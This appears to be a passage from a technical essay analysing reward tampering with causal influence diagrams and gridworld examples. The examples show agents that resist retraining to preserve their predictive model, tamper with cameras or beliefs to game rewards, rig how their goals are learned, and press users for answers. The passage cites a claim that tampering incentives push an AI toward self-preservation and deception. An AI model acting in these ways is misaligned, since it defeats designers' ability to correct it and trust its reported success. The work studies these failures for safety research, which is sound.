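An agent whose goal is defined on its observations also uses the box, to produce the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal. Because this agent prefers early success, it needs very little confidence that the box exists. If three fake observations would satisfy a goal that otherwise takes ten real actions, the agent only needs to believe the box exists with a probability above $2^{-7}$ (which is less than 1 per cent). The third agent tries to predict its own inputs, and programs the box to produce a predictable sequence.

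The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its utility rises as it rules out more of the environments that could have produced its history. It knows which program it has put in the box, so the output can never rule out more environments than the raw observation would. The output is a garbling, in the previous section's terms, and an agent whose utility is information can't gain from one. Ring and Orseau claim only that the optimal version of this agent will not use the box consistently.

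The goal-seeker and the predictor blind themselves when they enter the box because they have to replace what they observe. The gridworld agent also blinds itself when it covers all four tiles. The reinforcement learner in the box changes only its reward and still receives the rest of its observation, so it is in the same position as an agent with separate cameras, even though it has one input channel. The check on tampering is weaker when an agent can falsify its reward without falsifying any information it needs, and a separate camera is only one way to make that possible.

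So far, nothing outside the box could harm the agents. When Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite an agent's code, information becomes valuable again. The goal-seeker may look for a safe place before using the box, and the predictor faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", since learning about threats means making prediction errors. The reinforcement learner can use the box and watch for danger at the same time. In a simplified case, its optimal behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that the mere possibility of future reward tampering would give an advanced AI strong reasons to preserve itself and to deceive. If so, a tampering agent may keep watching its surroundings because it needs information, without returning to its task.

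### When tampering needs no information

Two results from 2025 do without the check, and their assumptions show what the check depends on. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) let an action affect the observation directly as well as through the state. They assume that one such action is always available and yields the maximum observed reward of 1 in every state, while an action that works on the task yields at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. The manipulating action is then better than any task action by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however much the agent cares about the future. With $r_{\text{task}} = 0.8$, the advantage is at least 0.2.

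Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considers an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. This action is optimal whatever the agent believes about the state of the world. Afterward, no reward depends on any observation, so the picture cannot affect the next reward through the agent's next action, and the agent would receive the same rewards if it could no longer see.

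Both proofs are short because their conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. The gridworld does not satisfy these assumptions, since an agent with a taped lens still has to find the goal area. The assumptions describe the extreme case in which the agent has nothing left to find out after tampering. How closely a real system approaches that case is an empirical question.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

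The reward function in the gridworld counts diamonds in a single picture, but it could also use the agent's earlier pictures and actions. Claim 7 of the reward-tampering paper states that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then some reward function based on the full history avoids the problem. The proof constructs one that rewards the agent only for as long as it follows the right policy, which is possible because the full history shows exactly which deterministic policy the agent has followed so far. In the gridworld, this function would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops, but not one that fetched a fake diamond.

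Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this solution is hardly practical. Designers who knew the right policy in such detail could program it directly and would not need a learning agent. They want to write a reward function that detects when the task is complete, and leave the agent to find an efficient way to complete it. A suitable policy may not even exist, because in an unknown or random environment it requires observations that reveal something about how the task is going. The other proposal from Everitt and colleagues bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the state.

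A reward function can do more than count diamonds in one picture without prescribing every move. The fakes in the gridworld follow the agent, while a real diamond stays where it is until something pushes it. A reward function could therefore compare successive pictures with the agent's moves and exclude any diamond that travels with the camera. This works only because the designers know how these fakes behave. An agent that could tape a moving picture to its lens would get around this rule.

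*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests a rule of this intermediate kind. In a small simulated world, people ask for water and a learner must serve them within two steps, although it gets more reward from a task of its own. Balogh then added a "hide" action, which gives the same reward as a fast version of that task and falsifies the evidence of neglect. In one variant, the report always shows that all is well, but the learner still observes the person correctly. In the other, the person disappears from the learner's view.

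A learner that judged its actions by the reports came to hide on virtually every step. It caused 0.264 harmful events per step, about 22 times the unavoidable level of 0.012, while its reported rate was zero. A second learner, which judged actions by the observed change in the person's state, stayed at the unavoidable level. Its rule worked even when the person vanished, because it compared the situation before and after, and counted a request that disappeared without any water being given as a harm.

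The comparison favours the second learner somewhat, since Balogh gave it the rule itself and a model of the ordinary actions. Balogh also concedes that a learner able to fake the relief, not just hide its absence, would defeat the rule. Fake diamonds are this kind of deception, because they add evidence of success rather than remove evidence of failure. A history-based reward for the gridworld would need something more like the test for diamonds that move with the camera.

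History-based rewards cannot help once the agent replaces the reward function itself, as in Nayebi's example. Everitt and colleagues point out that the original function can then no longer penalize the agent.

### The four tests on the observation

We now apply the tests to the second picture, $O_2$. For value of information, response incentive and value of control, the decision is the action $A_2$ that follows the picture. For the instrumental control incentive, the decision is the earlier action $A_1$, with the rule for $A_2$ fixed in advance. The table shows which of these the graph admits with a shared camera and with separate cameras, where we assume that the agent doesn't see the reward function's picture.

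| Picture | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Directed paths to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both | yes | yes | yes | yes | direct, and through the agent's next action |
| Agent's own | yes | yes | yes | yes | only through the agent's next action |
| Reward function's own | yes | no | yes | yes | only direct |

The last column is the most useful because separating the cameras splits one node with two kinds of incentive into two nodes with one kind each. The agent would influence its own picture only for information, and the reward function's picture only for direct control. Separate cameras therefore make the incentive to tamper easiest to see in the graph, but they also remove the check on it, because the agent can tamper with the reward function's picture without spoiling its own.

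The instrumental control incentive does not distinguish tampering from honest work. Pushing a real diamond into the goal area also changes the picture and earns reward along $S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, so an honest agent also has an incentive to get a diamond into the picture. The two policies differ in whether the agent changes the picture through the state or through the observation parameter.

Testing the observation parameter instead comes closer but doesn't settle the matter. As with the firmware upgrade that carried a fee, the answer is "yes" even over 15 steps, when collecting four fakes isn't worthwhile for the agent. An agent that turned its head or wiped dirt off the lens would also change this parameter. To distinguish tampering from maintenance, the modeller needs to know the range the designers intended, which no arrow represents. The graph also doesn't show whether the history-based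 solution has been adopted. A reward function that counts diamonds in the latest picture and one that rejects moving diamonds both fit a graph in which reward may depend on the history, and the tampering path is there with either function.

The graph also contains no node for the real payoff. We can add one for the number of diamonds delivered, with an arrow from the state but none from the picture, and make it the utility node. Taping the lens then cannot raise expected utility, because a taped picture carries no information about the state that the clear one lacks. An optimal agent that spends moves on collecting fakes in this grid must therefore be pursuing the observed reward. This inference depends on nobody else in the grid responding to the state of the lens, so it does not carry over to the first robot's warehouse, where somebody does respond.

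## An agent rewarded according to its own beliefs

The gridworld agent earns reward for its fake diamonds even if it knows they are fake, because the reward function receives only the picture. One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the diamonds.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard (2011) proposed this remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* in response to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. He starts from his own motives. When his dogs are out of sight in the kitchen, he judges how happy they are from his mental model of them rather than from what he currently sees or hears. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make that model less accurate.

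The formal version has two steps. The agent first learns a model q of its environment from its history h, the full list of its actions and observations so far. It then computes utility from the model's hidden states:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

Here z is one possible history of the hidden states and $u_q$ is the utility of that history. The agent averages this utility over all possible histories, weighting each by its probability given the agent's past actions and observations.

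Suppose the gridworld agent thinks there is a 0.3 probability of a diamond in the goal area, and a diamond there has a utility of 1. A clear picture of a diamond might raise both the probability and the utility to 0.95. If the agent has just taped a fake over that part of the lens, it would see the same picture whether or not a diamond was there, so both stay at 0.3. The two histories end in the same picture and differ only in an earlier action, so utility has to depend on actions as well as observations. In Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), it depends on the entire history, because the agent infers its model from all of it.

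Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, also objected to agents that maximise the reward they receive. He called an agent that applies a utility function to its whole history an observation-utility maximiser, as Everitt and colleagues note in their reward-tampering paper. Hibbard's agent fits that description too, because his formula assigns a number to every history. But Hibbard's designer specifies which states of the world are good, and the learned model infers which histories are evidence of them. If the utility function were defined directly on observations, the designer would have to specify which sequences of pictures are good.

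Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples rather than a general proof. In one, a true-or-false variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the variable's next value. It can replace its observation with any value, which serves as a delusion box. Without the box, it knows the next value on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it always uses the box, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it doesn't use the box. If its utility depended instead on matching the *observation*, it could set every observation to agree with its prediction and average 1.

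The agent in this example needs its observations to make good predictions, so it has an incentive for information, which discourages it from falsifying them. Hibbard points out that this incentive can disappear. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without further observations. It then has no reason to keep its observations accurate, though it gains nothing from falsifying them either.

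### The belief state in the diagram

Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's proposal into a causal influence diagram. The agent has a predictive model, written $\Theta^{PM}$, which forecasts future observations from past observations and actions. The belief state $B_t$ summarises whatever the model needs from the history. It may be a list of probabilities for the hidden states, or the internal state of a recurrent neural network. The reward function takes the belief state as its input, which gives the path

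$$S_t \to O_t \to B_t \to R_t.$$

The belief state also has incoming arrows from the previous belief state, the previous action and the predictive model. The picture no longer has an arrow directly into reward, as it did in the camera example, and now affects reward only through the agent's belief state.

A reward function that takes an agent's beliefs as input must be designed for the way the agent represents them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 and not state 2. One predictive model may represent this as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If state 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area, and the reward is the first of the two numbers, the agent receives a reward of 0.9 with the first model and 0.1 with the second, although its confidence and the diamond's location are the same in both cases.

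If the agent switches from the first model to the second, it receives the most reward when it is sure that the goal area is empty, so it pushes the diamond out again. Everitt and colleagues call such behaviour time-inconsistent, because the agent's preferred policy changes although nothing in the environment has. Tampering could cause this switch, but so could ordinary further training. Hibbard's version has the same problem. His designer provides a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", which must match some structure in the learned model, and the match may change when the model does.

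### Planning with a model that may change

An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive could replace its predictive model with one that is always certain the goal area is full. This is belief corruption, and it does not require touching the camera. It follows the path $A_1 \to \Theta^{PM}_2 \to B^2_2 \to R^2_2$, where the superscript on $B$ shows which model produced the belief.

To prevent it, Everitt and colleagues have the agent evaluate every future situation with its *current* predictive model. The reward the agent maximises at step 1 depends on $B^1_3$, the belief its current model would form from the history up to step 3. If a second model has replaced the first by then, the agent will hold the belief $B^2_3$ instead, but this belief does not count towards the reward it maximises at step 1. The diagram therefore treats the agent at each step as a separate decision-maker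 with its own rewards.

The agent at step 1 still has to predict what the agent at step 2 will do. Everitt and colleagues consider two designs, TI-considering and TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. A TI-considering agent expects its successor to choose using whatever model the successor has by then. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all later actions itself, using its present model.

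For the TI-considering agent, we can follow the arrows out of the second model, $\Theta^{PM}_2$. They lead to the beliefs it produces, to the next predictive model and to the successor's action $A^2_2$. None leads directly to the state of the world, and the second model's beliefs do not enter the first agent's rewards. Every route from the second model to those rewards therefore passes through a later action, as in

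$$A^1_1 \to \Theta^{PM}_2 \to A^2_2 \to B^1_3 \to R^1_3.$$

The first agent can gain from influencing the second model only by changing what its successor does. One way to make the successor pursue the first agent's objective is to pass on the same model. A TI-considering agent *may* therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8 of the paper).

Suppose engineers plan to retrain the model after step 1, and the new model will list the two states in the opposite order. If the agent prevents the retraining, its successor delivers the diamond and the old model assigns success a probability of 0.9, so the reward is 0.9. If the retraining goes ahead, the successor keeps the diamond out and the old model assigns success a probability of 0.1, so the reward is 0.1. The agent would give up almost 0.8 of reward to prevent the retraining, even if the new model were more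 accurate.

In the TI-ignoring agent's diagram, the planned action $A^1_2$ depends on the first model and its belief state, $\Theta^{PM}_1$ and $B^1_2$, rather than on the second model and its belief state. One link from the second model might remain, because the new model would be useful evidence if the engineers know where the diamonds are. Everitt and colleagues remove this link by having the agent assume that it will not use future models as evidence. No directed path then leads from the second model to any of the first agent's rewards, so the agent has no instrumental goal to influence that model (Claim 9). Unlike Claim 8, this result holds whatever the numbers are.

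The TI-ignoring agent expects 0.9 whether or not the retraining happens, so it would not give up even 0.01 to prevent it. Its forecast is wrong because the retrained successor will push the diamond out. It also has no reason to protect its model from accidents, and would take a slightly shorter route through a magnetic field that scrambles its memory. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, for changes to a reward function, the choice between the two types of agent depends on whether protection against accidents matters more than letting the user make changes. They also suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering, while Q-learning, which assumes that the best next action will follow, may be TI-ignoring.

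### What the two claims assume

Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed. Suppose the agent can change it from "the reward is the first number" to "the reward is always 1". An agent that maximises the reward it will receive will make this change, and its beliefs can remain perfectly accurate. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine belief-based rewards with a rule that the agent must evaluate the future using both its current reward function and its current model. If the reward function can change, the TI-considering agent also has an alternative to blocking the retraining. It could let the engineers swap the order of the states and change the reward function to use the second number.

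They also assume that the predictive model is private, so that neither the model nor its beliefs affect the world except through the agent's actions. Suppose that a guard at the goal area inspects each robot's memory and admits only 20 per cent of those that carry a map of the vault next door, but all of those that do not. The robot doesn't need the map to deliver its diamond. If it deletes the map, its chance of delivering the diamond rises from 0.2 to 1. The new path is

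$$A_1 \to \Theta^{PM}_2 \to S_3 \to B^1_3 \to R^1_3,$$

which passes through no later action, so even a TI-ignoring agent has an incentive to change its model. The gain is in the real payoff, so this is strategic ignorance, as with the first warehouse robot. Everitt and colleagues mention a parallel case for reward functions, in which an agent changes a reward function that others can read in order to convince them that it will cooperate.

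For belief-based rewards to solve the original problem, the reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose the belief state contains three probabilities: that the goal area holds a diamond, that it is empty, and that it holds only a picture of a diamond. The designer forgot about pictures and set the reward to 1 minus the probability that the area is empty. Trying to deliver the diamond succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the area empty, so the average reward is 0.9. Putting up a picture always works and produces the belief state (0, 0, 1), which gives a reward of 1, so the agent does that instead. It has not tampered with its predictive model and knows exactly what is in the goal area, but the chance that the area holds a diamond has fallen from 0.9 to 0.

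Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that the agent may "game" the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. They reply that an agent that does not tamper with its predictive model keeps a stable relationship between states and belief states, so its beliefs can be interpreted, at least in principle.

The beliefs must also contain the relevant information. In the gridworld, the lens starts clear and the agent can clear it again, so a model trained to predict pictures makes better predictions if it tracks the real diamonds behind the fakes. If no future picture could distinguish a diamond from a piece of glass, training would not lead the model to represent the difference, and no reward function based on its beliefs could reward one and not the other. A reward function based on the full history couldn't either, since the belief state only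 summarises that history.

### Whether the incentive disappears or moves

Claims 8 and 9 are about the predictive model, and do not by themselves show that the agent will leave its camera alone. With the observation parameter restored, the diagram still contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to B_2 \to R_2,$$

so the graph still admits an instrumental control incentive on the lens. Any protection has to come from how the agent updates its beliefs and how the reward function uses them.

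Suppose the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and takes its own actions into account. Let r(s) be the reward that state s deserves, and let the reward function pay the average of r(s) under the agent's beliefs. For any policy π, by the agent's own calculation,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(B_t)] = \sum_h P_\pi(h) \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, r(s) = \sum_s P_\pi(s)\, r(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(S_t)].$$

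The expected estimated utility equals the expected real payoff under every policy. The agent cannot expect to raise the estimate by falsifying a picture, because it knows it has done so and discounts the picture. It can raise the estimate only by doing something it expects to improve the world.

The equation fails if the reward is anything other than this average, even when the reward function reads every probability correctly. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody has already left a diamond in the goal area, and the agent's only task is to look. It can use a clear lens, tape over the lens, or use a slightly blurred one that always shows a real diamond but also shows a diamond in 1 out of 19 empty goal areas. If the blurred lens shows a diamond, the agent is exactly 95 per cent sure that one is there. The table gives the average reward under three reward functions.

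| Reward paid | Clear lens | Taped lens | Blurred lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that the diamond is there | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 if that probability is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.526 |
| 1 if that probability is at least 0.95, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.526 |

The real payoff is 0.5 throughout, since looking does not move the diamond. With the middle reward function, the agent tapes its lens to keep its belief at 50 per cent, which is enough for the full reward. It gains from having less information, but the real payoff does not rise. This is therefore belief corruption, even though the agent is right about how uncertain it is. People whose comfort depends on their beliefs can have a similar reason to avoid evidence.

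Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. The last row shows that this makes taping worthless and gives the agent a reason to seek evidence. The agent still has a small incentive to blur the lens, because it gets no more reward for perfect certainty than for 95 per cent confidence. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent cuts the possible gain from 0.026 to about 0.005.

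Belief-based rewards can therefore remove the incentive to corrupt belief formation if the agent evaluates the future with its current model and the reward function returns the correct average. If the reward function interprets some beliefs incorrectly or rewards uncertainty too highly, the agent has an incentive to bring about those beliefs. The incentive test cannot distinguish these cases because every row of the table fits the same graph.

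### Can anyone read the beliefs?

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, accept Hibbard's argument that an agent with a utility function over states has no reason to falsify its reward signal. They compare it to a person who refuses to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers the most pleasant delusions. Their practical objection is that somebody has to write the utility function, which is hard for a goal such as making people happy. The function must also work on the agent's internal representation, which the designers may not understand if the agent uses a neural network.

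A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine presents, partly answers this. Suppose we know the agent's utility function and can observe which policy it adopts after each of many local changes to its environment. If its policies are always close to optimal, then in almost all diagrams that meet certain regularity conditions, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. The error falls to zero for a perfectly optimal agent. An outsider could thus learn what the agent's model contains without examining its internals. But a belief-based reward function also requires knowing which internal numbers represent the belief that the diamond is in the goal area. The theorem also takes the agent's utility as known, which is a strong assumption when the worry is that the reward function may reward the wrong states.

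More recently, Africa and Ting have argued that to prevent this sort of tampering, the agent must not control its reward signal or be able to gain control of it. A belief-based reward appears to violate that requirement, since the agent's own model produces the reward function's input. Everitt and colleagues had already argued that isolating the reward process would not work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They instead try to remove the agent's reason to tamper. This approach is more ambitious, but it depends on building an agent that plans in the required way, and their paper leaves practical algorithms and experiments to future work.

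*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes a related failure in language models that revise their own answers. When the same model writes and judges, it may produce answers that exploit its own standards of judgement, raising its internal scores while the answers drift from the real objective. This can happen during use, without further training. The case suggests that keeping the evaluating model fixed is not enough to prevent such failures if answers can exploit its standards, although a judge's score is not quite a belief state.

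Another limitation of the equation for expected reward is that it computes both sides with the agent's own model. Suppose the model gives a conveyor belt a 95 per cent chance of carrying a diamond to the goal area, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Pushing the diamond by hand works 90 per cent of the time, as the model correctly predicts. The agent uses the belt and expects a reward of 0.95, but the actual reward averages 0.5.

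*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the true environment ranks them in the opposite order. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, but it also finds a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

That result applies to planning with learned models in general, but such errors may last longer when the reward comes from beliefs. If accurate ceiling cameras determined the reward, the agent would receive 0.5 on average from the belt and could learn that its model was wrong. An agent that computes its reward from its own beliefs and never sees the far end of the belt keeps receiving 0.95. Its estimated utility is too high, but this is a mistake rather than belief corruption, because the agent has not changed its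 observations or the way it forms beliefs.

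## An agent that can choose the evidence about its own goal

A belief-based reward function still needs a designer who can specify which states of the world are good. When nobody can do that, the agent may have to learn its goal from people, through their answers, choices and corrections. If it acts while still learning, its actions can affect what people tell it. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) described how an agent that follows its current values while learning its future ones has a motive to manipulate the learning.

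*Rigging is a form of wireheading* (wireheading means tampering with one's own reward) gives an example. A bot earns reward for admitting authorised users to the private part of a forum, and a user counts as authorised if they type the right password. While the bot can only ask for the password, it learns whether each user is authorised. Once it can send any message, it can tell everyone the password and then admit them all. This new ability adds an arrow to the graph from the bot's action to the fact it was supposed to discover.

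### Three sources, two learners

Suppose an agent has to collect either rocks or diamonds, and each is equally likely to be the goal. The agent gets a reward of 10 for collecting rocks if rocks are the goal, 4 for collecting diamonds if diamonds are the goal, and 0 for collecting the wrong item. Before collecting anything, it can ask one of two sources what the goal is. The first is an honest user who always names the true goal, and the second always gives the answer "rocks". The agent knows how both sources behave.

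One kind of learner treats any answer it gets as the true goal. If it asks the honest user, it hears "rocks" half the time and gets a reward of 10, and hears "diamonds" half the time and gets 4, so it expects 7. If it asks the biased source, it always hears "rocks", so it collects rocks and counts its reward as 10. It therefore asks the biased source, but rocks are the goal only half the time, so its true reward is 5 on average.

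A second learner takes into account how each source produces its answers. The biased source would say "rocks" whichever goal was correct, so after consulting it the learner would still consider both goals equally likely. It would then collect rocks, with an expected value of 5. Asking the honest user has an expected value of 7, so the learner asks the user.

The table adds a third source, which tosses a coin to decide what to say.

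| Source | Settling learner, estimated utility | Settling learner, real payoff | Second learner, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Coin | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Always "rocks" | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The settling learner raises its estimated utility by 3 and lowers the real payoff by 2 when it chooses the biased source over the user. This is belief corruption, even though the agent has not changed its camera or its predictive model.

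The settling learner also breaks the rule of probability that an agent's current confidence must equal the confidence it expects to have later. Before asking the biased source, it gives rocks a 50 per cent chance, yet it already knows that asking will make it certain of rocks. The belief-based agent was protected because its expected estimate equalled its expected real payoff, and that equality depended on the same rule. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* warns that such a process can pass for ordinary Bayesian learning. For example, an agent might start with even odds on "cake" and "death" and update on whatever the programmer says. If it can influence what the programmer says, it can choose its own goal.

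### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give exact definitions. A learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of the history h of actions and observations. Write e(h) for the average of those reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy π that the agent could follow. From the start, this means that

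$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

does not depend on π. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. The settling learner's process is riggable, because asking the user gives an even mixture of the two reward functions and asking the biased source gives the one for rocks.

The stronger property is being *uninfluenceable*. Let μ stand for the environment, which includes how each source would answer if asked. A process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns reward functions on the basis of the environment alone, and the history serves only as evidence about the environment:

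$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The second learner fits this definition, since its goal is a fact that no question can change. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* starts from a simpler version, in which all uncertainty about the correct reward function comes from uncertainty about the initial state.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If the two answers are independent and each is equally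 likely to be either career, the choice of parent doesn't change the expected outcome, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", η would have to make each career certainly correct, which is impossible.

All three versions of the story have the same arrows and differ only in the probabilities of the parents' answers. A graph in which the answer determines the learned goal therefore cannot show whether the process is riggable.

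An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the pieces, so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50 per cent chance, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

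Worse, a riggable process can lead an agent to accept a certain loss. Suppose that asking the biased source subtracts 1 point whatever the goal is. The settling learner still expects 9 points from asking it and 7 from asking the user, so it asks the biased source. Armstrong and colleagues use a modified version of the career example to show that such an agent may choose an option that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, and that every riggable process leads to it under some relabelling of its reward functions.

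### An agent that declines to ask

The paper also tests the career example in a small gridworld. The agent starts between its parents, with the father one square away and the mother two. Money to the north gives a banker a reward of 10, and a stethoscope to the south gives a doctor a reward of 1. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward function is an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's. The mother's answer counts as correct, and the comparison agent pursues whichever career she would name.

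In one setting, both parents are certain to say "doctor". The comparison agent goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9. The standard agent never asks, because it would then have to pursue the doctor's reward. It takes the money instead, scoring 4.9 on its mixed reward function but −0.1 on the correct one.

The agent's refusal to ask its parents is belief corruption, because its real payoff is one point lower than the comparison agent's. It could already predict their answer, and not asking only kept that answer out of its reward function. An onlooker could mistake this for strategic ignorance, since the agent avoids information and does better by its own measure.

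When the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the standard agent makes the opposite mistake by walking to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, so it earns 9.5 instead of 9.9. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer. It expects to earn 5.2, but its true average is 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the agent that relies on the mother.

### The path that disappears

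We can draw the settling learner's problem with a first decision Q (whom to ask), the answer D, the learned goal L, a second decision A (what to collect) and the utility U. The true goal G affects the answer if the agent asks the honest user. Two directed paths run from the first decision to utility:

$$Q \to D \to L \to U \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q \to D \to A \to U.$$

The first path lets the agent raise its score by changing the standard it is scored against. This path passes through no later decision, so it gives the agent an incentive for direct control over the answer. G has no arrow into U because this learner's score depends on the true goal only through what somebody says about it.

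In *direct learning*, one of the remedies that Everitt and colleagues analyse in their reward-tampering paper, the agent's reward depends on the intended reward function itself. The agent never observes this function and has only the user's data as evidence about it. In the example, we delete L and draw an arrow from G to U. This removes the path $Q \to D \to L \to U$ but leaves $Q \to D \to A \to U$. The path $D \leftarrow G \to U$ is also active, so the answer carries information about which actions will earn reward, and the agent still has an incentive for information but none for direct control.

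Claim 4 of the paper states generally that the only instrumental goal a direct-learning agent may have for the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The claim makes three assumptions about which arrows are missing from the diagram. First, the data must affect the world only through the agent's actions, as the predictive model had to for Claims 8 and 9. Second, the intended goal must not affect how the world behaves, or the answer would be useful as evidence about something else. Third, rewards must not depend on the data, an assumption the settling learner violates.

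As with the camera, the instrumental control test gives "yes" in both diagrams, so only the paths show the difference between the two learners.

A mistake in implementation can easily undo the design. Everitt and colleagues warn against forming a best guess of the goal from the data so far and then using that guess to score every imagined future. An agent built this way would give rocks a fixed value of 5 and diamonds a fixed value of 2. It would expect 5 from collecting rocks whether or not it asked anyone, so it would have no reason to visit the honest user. It would value the visit at 7 only if it took into account what it would learn there.

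### The goal somebody would have given

The other remedy uses a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise the reward function written there an hour ago, it cannot influence that function. If it is told to maximise the one that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximise the one that *would have been* there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write a note, but the note gives it no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

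The same construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. We fix a default policy π and give each environment the reward functions that the process would have learned under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

Everitt and colleagues call the default a safe policy. They draw the result as a twin network, which has one copy of each variable for what happens and another for what would have happened under the safe policy. Reward depends on the actual states and the counterfactual reward function. Under assumptions like those of Claim 4, the agent's only instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one (Claim 5).

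If the safe policy in the example is to ask the honest user, the agent pursues whatever the user would have said. But if the designers mistakenly choose a policy of asking the biased source, the counterfactual answer is always "rocks". The agent then always collects rocks and credits itself with a reward of 10, while the real reward is 5. It has manipulated nothing, and its learning process is still uninfluenceable by definition, which means that the agent cannot choose its goal but not that the goal is correct.

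A counterfactual agent may also ignore a genuine correction. If the user notices a problem only because of something the agent did, the user would not have made the correction under the safe policy, so it does not affect the agent's reward.

### What the agent would do for an answer

Neither claim removes the agent's incentive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues consider this incentive often desirable, since the agent tries to find out what people want, but they mention an agent that "forcefully interrogates the user". Armstrong and colleagues' result does not rule out such interrogation either, because an agent that cannot choose what it learns may still speed up the learning.

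Suppose that the honest user answers a polite question only 60 per cent of the time but always answers under pressure, still truthfully. Asking politely has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2, and pressing has an expected payoff of 7. The agent therefore presses unless pressing carries a penalty greater than 0.8. If every payoff were ten times larger, the penalty would have to exceed 8. Neither candidate goal includes the user's comfort, so the designers would have to foresee the problem and add a penalty to both.

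Pressing makes the agent better informed and raises the real payoff along with the estimate, so it is neither strategic ignorance nor belief corruption. It harms something that the payoff omits.

### The prior and the likelihood

A direct-learning agent needs a prior, which gives the probability of each goal before any data, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each answer for each goal. The calculations above assume that both are right.

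Suppose the agent's prior probability for rocks is 90 per cent, when the true probability is still 50 per cent, and visiting the honest user lowers its reward by 0.5. The agent expects 9 from collecting rocks at once and 9.4 − 0.5 = 8.9 from asking first. It therefore doesn't ask, and averages 5 when asking would have averaged 6.5. If the prior gives the true goal zero probability, no answer can correct it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about methods that infer goals from behaviour. Restricting the candidate reward functions can make such methods more reliable, but only if the true one is among the candidates.

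The likelihood is harder to get right. The agent never observes the intended goal, so it can't learn from its data how answers relate to goals, and the designer has to specify the relation. If the designer describes the biased source as honest, the agent expects 7 from either source and will go to whichever is closer. Everitt and colleagues note that one common choice is to assume that people act roughly rationally towards their goals, making worse mistakes less often. This assumption does not describe data that the agent has tampered with. An agent with a bad likelihood may also dismiss a correction it should accept. With the counterfactual design, the designer doesn't have to specify a likelihood if the agent can learn how users update reward functions and users update them the same way in the counterfactual world.

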